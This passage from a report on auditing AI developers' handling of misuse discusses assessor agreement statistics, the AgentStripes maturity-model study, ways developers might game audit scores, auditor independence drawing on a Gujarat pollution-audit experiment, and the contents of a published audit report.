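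Kappa falls when nearly all the answers are the same. If each assessor had marked 34 requirements as met and they had still agreed on 32 overall, kappa would be only 0.22. Statisticians regard this as a flaw, and some prefer Gwet's AC1, which is less sensitive to it and would give 0.66 for the first example and 0.73 for the second. But the lower kappa does reflect a real problem, because the assessors in the second example each found six failures and had only two in common. A second auditor should confirm a reported failure more than a third of the time, so the audit should report agreement on failures separately.

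The assessors then discuss the eight disagreements. If they read a requirement differently, someone should rewrite it, and if one of them overlooked a document, they can correct the rating. They should publish the level of agreement from before this discussion, because agreement afterwards will usually be close to 100 per cent. They should also report whether they reached the same stages, since a single disagreement over a core requirement can change a stage, while several over ordinary requirements may only make it provisional.

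### The AgentStripes study

Naik and colleagues found no other maturity model for AI agents that reported how consistently assessors assigned its levels. Their results from October 2026 are therefore useful, even though they graded software rather than developers. Their model gives one version of an agent from 0 to 7 stripes. Assessors rate 40 capabilities, such as whether the agent can keep running without limit, from 0 to 3. They separately grade the evidence for each rating, from documentation up to independent testing. The ratings, adjusted for evidence and severity, produce a score that determines the number of stripes, but three gates can keep the agent at a lower level. One gate covers basics such as usable instructions, one covers safety, and one requires the developer to demonstrate safe behaviour in actual runs.

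The researchers applied the model to 30 public repositories of agent code, using AI models as judges. They didn't run the agents for these ratings, so no repository could get more than two stripes. Seventeen got one stripe and one got two. The other 12 were undetermined because the judges saw only a selection of each repository's files, which left out a file they needed.

When a second panel judged the same selections of files, 27 of the 30 levels stayed the same, with a kappa of 0.79. Panels that saw different selections from 22 repositories agreed on only 11 of the 22 levels, and the kappa of 0.09 was no better than chance. The panels still gave similar ratings to the capabilities that both could assess. The levels differed mainly because one panel could rate a capability that the other had to leave blank, and a single blank can determine whether a gate is passed.

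Two auditors who read the same 93 case files might likewise agree closely and still both be misled about the thousands they didn't read. A second team should therefore draw its own sample at least once. Some differences between the teams' results will then be due to chance. As shown earlier, a developer whose reviewers break the procedure in only 1 per cent of cases has about a 24 per cent chance of failing the test of 93, so two teams with separate samples would reach different verdicts on it about 36 per cent of the time, even if they would judge any given file the same way. If the teams agree in advance to pool their 186 cases and allow up to four failures, a pass still gives 95 per cent confidence that the failure rate is below 5 per cent, and this developer's chance of failing drops to 4 per cent.

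The study also showed that thresholds can matter far more than weights. When the researchers randomly varied the weights and several other scoring settings 2,000 times, no more than one of the 30 final levels changed in any trial. Lowering the safety gate by one rating point changed 13 of them. The same may be true of the illustrative scale, so its thresholds, such as 99 per cent coverage, need testing before anyone debates the areas' weights.

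These results come from the model's developers, who all work at the Bengaluru company Algen.AI. They revised the rules after seeing results from the same repositories, and they state that nobody has yet shown that more stripes mean fewer failures. All their judges came from one family of AI models and may miss the same problems. Adding judges from other companies may help less than expected, because Ghanem and Al-Bander cite a study in which nine AI judges from seven model families provided only about as much information as two independent ones.

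### How a developer could game the score

A developer can improve its stages or published figures without getting better at stopping misuse. The invented examples below show what an assessor should look for.

The simplest way to game the score is to narrow the definition of an incident. Suppose a developer decides that fraud counts only if a victim has lost money. Its total falls from 400 to 150 while the number of accounts it bans for fraud hardly changes, and that mismatch is a sign that the definition has narrowed. The assessor should apply the same definition every year, and should also count a sample of this year's cases under the developer's old rule to show how much of the fall came from the new wording.

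Staff can also avoid reporting rules and deadlines by underrating the severity of cases, since many of these requirements apply only to serious ones. The assessor should look for a large number of cases rated just below the threshold, and for ratings lowered shortly before a deadline. The register should keep every earlier rating and record who changed it and when. Blind re-rating of minor cases, described earlier, shows whether the lower ratings were justified.

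Before an audit visit, staff may tidy the files by adding reasons to old decisions or filling in missing dates. The system's edit history would then show a burst of changes after the developer received notice of the audit. To guard against this tidying, the developer can deposit a sealed copy of the register with an outsider every month, and the assessor can draw the sample from those copies. But a sealed copy proves only that nobody changed the entries later, and a register that omits every case from one product could still look complete. Ghanem and Al-Bander warn that an authentic record may cover only part of what a reader assumes it covers, so they want each record to state what it was drawn from, what it leaves out and why.

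A developer can also shop for a lenient auditor. It might ask several firms how they would interpret a difficult requirement and hire the one with the most lenient reading, or dismiss a firm that produces a harsh draft. The audit report should name every auditor the developer has engaged in the past three years and explain why any of them left. Brundage and colleagues recommend standard contract terms so that a company can't choose its auditor by negotiating weaker access or reporting duties.

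The most damaging way to game the score is to detect fewer cases, so that fewer need reporting. Suppose a developer finds 40 cases that it should report to the police and reports 36. Its reporting rate is 90 per cent, below the 95 per cent that stage 4 requires. It then raises its classifier's threshold, finds only the 10 most obvious cases and reports all of them. Its reporting rate is now 100 per cent, although the police receive 26 fewer reports.

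An assessor may notice that flags fell right after a threshold change while complaints from users and tips from other companies did not. Running saved traffic through the classifier at the old threshold would show how many flags the change removed. The scale could also cap the score for outside reporting at stage 3 until the developer reaches stage 4 for detection, since only stage 4 requires an estimate of missed misuse. This rule would sometimes limit the score of a developer that reports well, but it would stop a developer from reaching the top stage by looking for less misuse.

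Some controls do nothing in practice. Naik and colleagues warn of agents with a limit so high it never takes effect, or an approval step that approves everything by default. TD Bank's Zelle rules failed in much the same way. An assessor can expose such controls by trying to trigger them.

### Who pays the auditor

In most audits of this kind, the developer chooses the auditor, pays it and decides whether to hire it again. The auditor may therefore soften a finding even if nobody asks it to.

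*Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) measured the effect of letting industrial plants hire their own pollution auditors in the Indian state of Gujarat. The state already had safeguards. Auditors needed recertification every two years, could audit a plant for at most three years in a row, and could lose their licence for false reports. Yet plants often paid less for an audit than it would have cost to take the pollution readings, which suggests that auditors weren't always taking them.

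The researchers studied 473 plants over two years and randomly chose about half for a new system with four parts:

- The plant had to use an auditor assigned at random.
- A central fund paid the auditor a fixed fee, high enough to cover the work.
- A technical agency made unannounced visits to repeat a random fifth of the readings.
- In the second year, auditors' pay depended partly on how accurate their readings were.

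Under the old system, 29 per cent of audits falsely reported that a plant met the pollution standard, often with a reading just below the limit. Auditors in the new system were 80 per cent less likely to make such a false report. Some auditors worked under both systems at once and reported more truthfully under the new one, so the improvement didn't come only from using more honest auditors. The plants in the new system also cut their pollution.

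This is strong evidence that payment and oversight affect what auditors report. It doesn't show which of the four parts mattered most, because the researchers tested them together. The results also might not carry over to AI developers. Repeat checks would be the easiest part to copy, since a second team could judge a fifth of the first team's cases again without notice. Random assignment would be harder, because there are few large AI developers and few auditors who understand their systems. Paying for accuracy would need cases with known answers, such as tests that an overseer planted without telling the auditor.

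Brundage and colleagues list several other sources of payment, including insurers, a fund run by a regulator, a levy on the industry, and business customers in high-risk sectors. They don't recommend one because there is little evidence on how well they work. An insurer has a financial reason to want an audit to be accurate, but mainly about losses it would have to cover. It may care little about romance fraud if victims can't claim against the developer. A levy would stop a developer from withholding payment from an auditor who criticizes it, if the industry didn't control who received the money.

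Until such arrangements exist, auditors can at least limit their dependence on the companies they audit. Other professions often treat a client as a threat to independence if it provides more than 10 or 15 per cent of a firm's fees. Brundage and colleagues think AI may need a higher limit because there are so few leading developers. An auditor whose income came equally from the six companies that signed the White House accord would get about 17 per cent from each. Brundage and colleagues also recommend that lead auditors hold no direct shares in the company they audit, that audit firms keep consulting separate, and that staff wait before moving between an auditor and a company it audits.

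NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026) reports that outside evaluators have no uniform rules, may have conflicts of interest, and have less power than the companies. Many are nonprofits, but even a nonprofit has a reason to stay on good terms with a developer if it needs permission to see the developer's next model. In Federal News Network's *I audit tech companies for a living* (2026), a working auditor argues that a credible market would protect careful auditors from cheaper competitors who do the work badly. Auditors have a commercial interest in such rules, but the low prices in Gujarat support the argument.

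Besides money, political pressure and ideological ties can threaten auditors' independence. According to PBS News' *AP sources* (2026), staff at the US government's AI safety centre, officially an independent division of the Commerce Department, have been reporting informally to a White House office. A government assessor might therefore be pressured to favour or punish a company. *Inside the scramble for trusted AI cops* (Curi, 2026) reports that critics have attacked some evaluators for close ties to effective altruism, a philanthropic movement in which many people worry about extreme risks from AI. Such ties don't prove bias, but readers can only judge them if auditors disclose them.

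An assessor's tools can also weaken its independence, for example if it uses the developer's own AI model to read case files. Ghanem and Al-Bander would give such an audit a low grade even if a regulator had appointed the auditor. They also cap the grade when an auditor won't disclose which model it used. For misuse cases, the assessor should use a model from another company.

### What the published report should contain

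Naik and colleagues say that a bare number of stripes doesn't count as a result, and the same should apply to stages. A summary for the invented developer might look like this:

| Item | Entry |
|---|---|
| Scope | The developer's own apps and its programming interface with ordinary logging, which together carry 75 per cent of requests |
| Dates | Records from January to June 2027; tests completed on 20 August 2027; version 1 of the criteria |
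| Stages | Detection 3, investigation 3, case records 2, outside reporting 1, learning from cases 3 |
| Evidence grades | Sampled operating records for detection, investigation and learning; documents for case records and outside reporting |
| Assurance level | 2 (moderate) |
| Independence | The developer chose and paid the auditor and provides 8 per cent of its income |
| Agreement | Before discussion, two assessors agreed on 32 of 40 requirements (kappa 0.52) and on the stage in four of five areas |
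| Gaps | The cloud company refused access to its logs (15 per cent of requests); some customers' data isn't kept (10 per cent); the open-weight model is unrated |
| Expiry | 20 August 2028, or earlier if a listed event occurs |

Below the summary, the report should give the reasoning for each stage, any requirement the assessor couldn't check, and recommendations. Brundage and colleagues suggest giving the company's board the full report and the public a shorter version, with the auditor's statement that it is a fair summary. The lead auditor should also sign the findings, a practice they say has improved results in financial auditing.

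The developer should be able to correct factual errors in the draft and dispute a rating. The report should print any objection alongside the assessor's answer, so that readers can see whether the developer supplied new evidence.

The listed events should void only the ratings they affect:

- Detection lapses if the developer replaces a main classifier, stops scoring a route, or opens a new one that carries more than 5 per cent of requests.
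- Investigation, case records and outside reporting lapse if the developer changes its definition of an incident or its severity levels.
- Outside reporting also lapses if a new reporting law takes effect.
- Every rating lapses if the developer gave the assessor false records.

Developers often adjust classifier thresholds, so a full audit after each change would be impractical. The assessor can instead keep a private set of test messages and rerun them after a change. If the share flagged falls by more than five percentage points, the detection rating lapses. This works only if the developer agrees not to keep the messages or train its classifiers on them.

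The contract should require the developer to tell the auditor about a listed event within 14 days. The public report would then show the affected area as "lapsed", with its last stage and the date, until someone tests it again. If the developer conceals the event, the auditor should withdraw the whole report and publish the reason.
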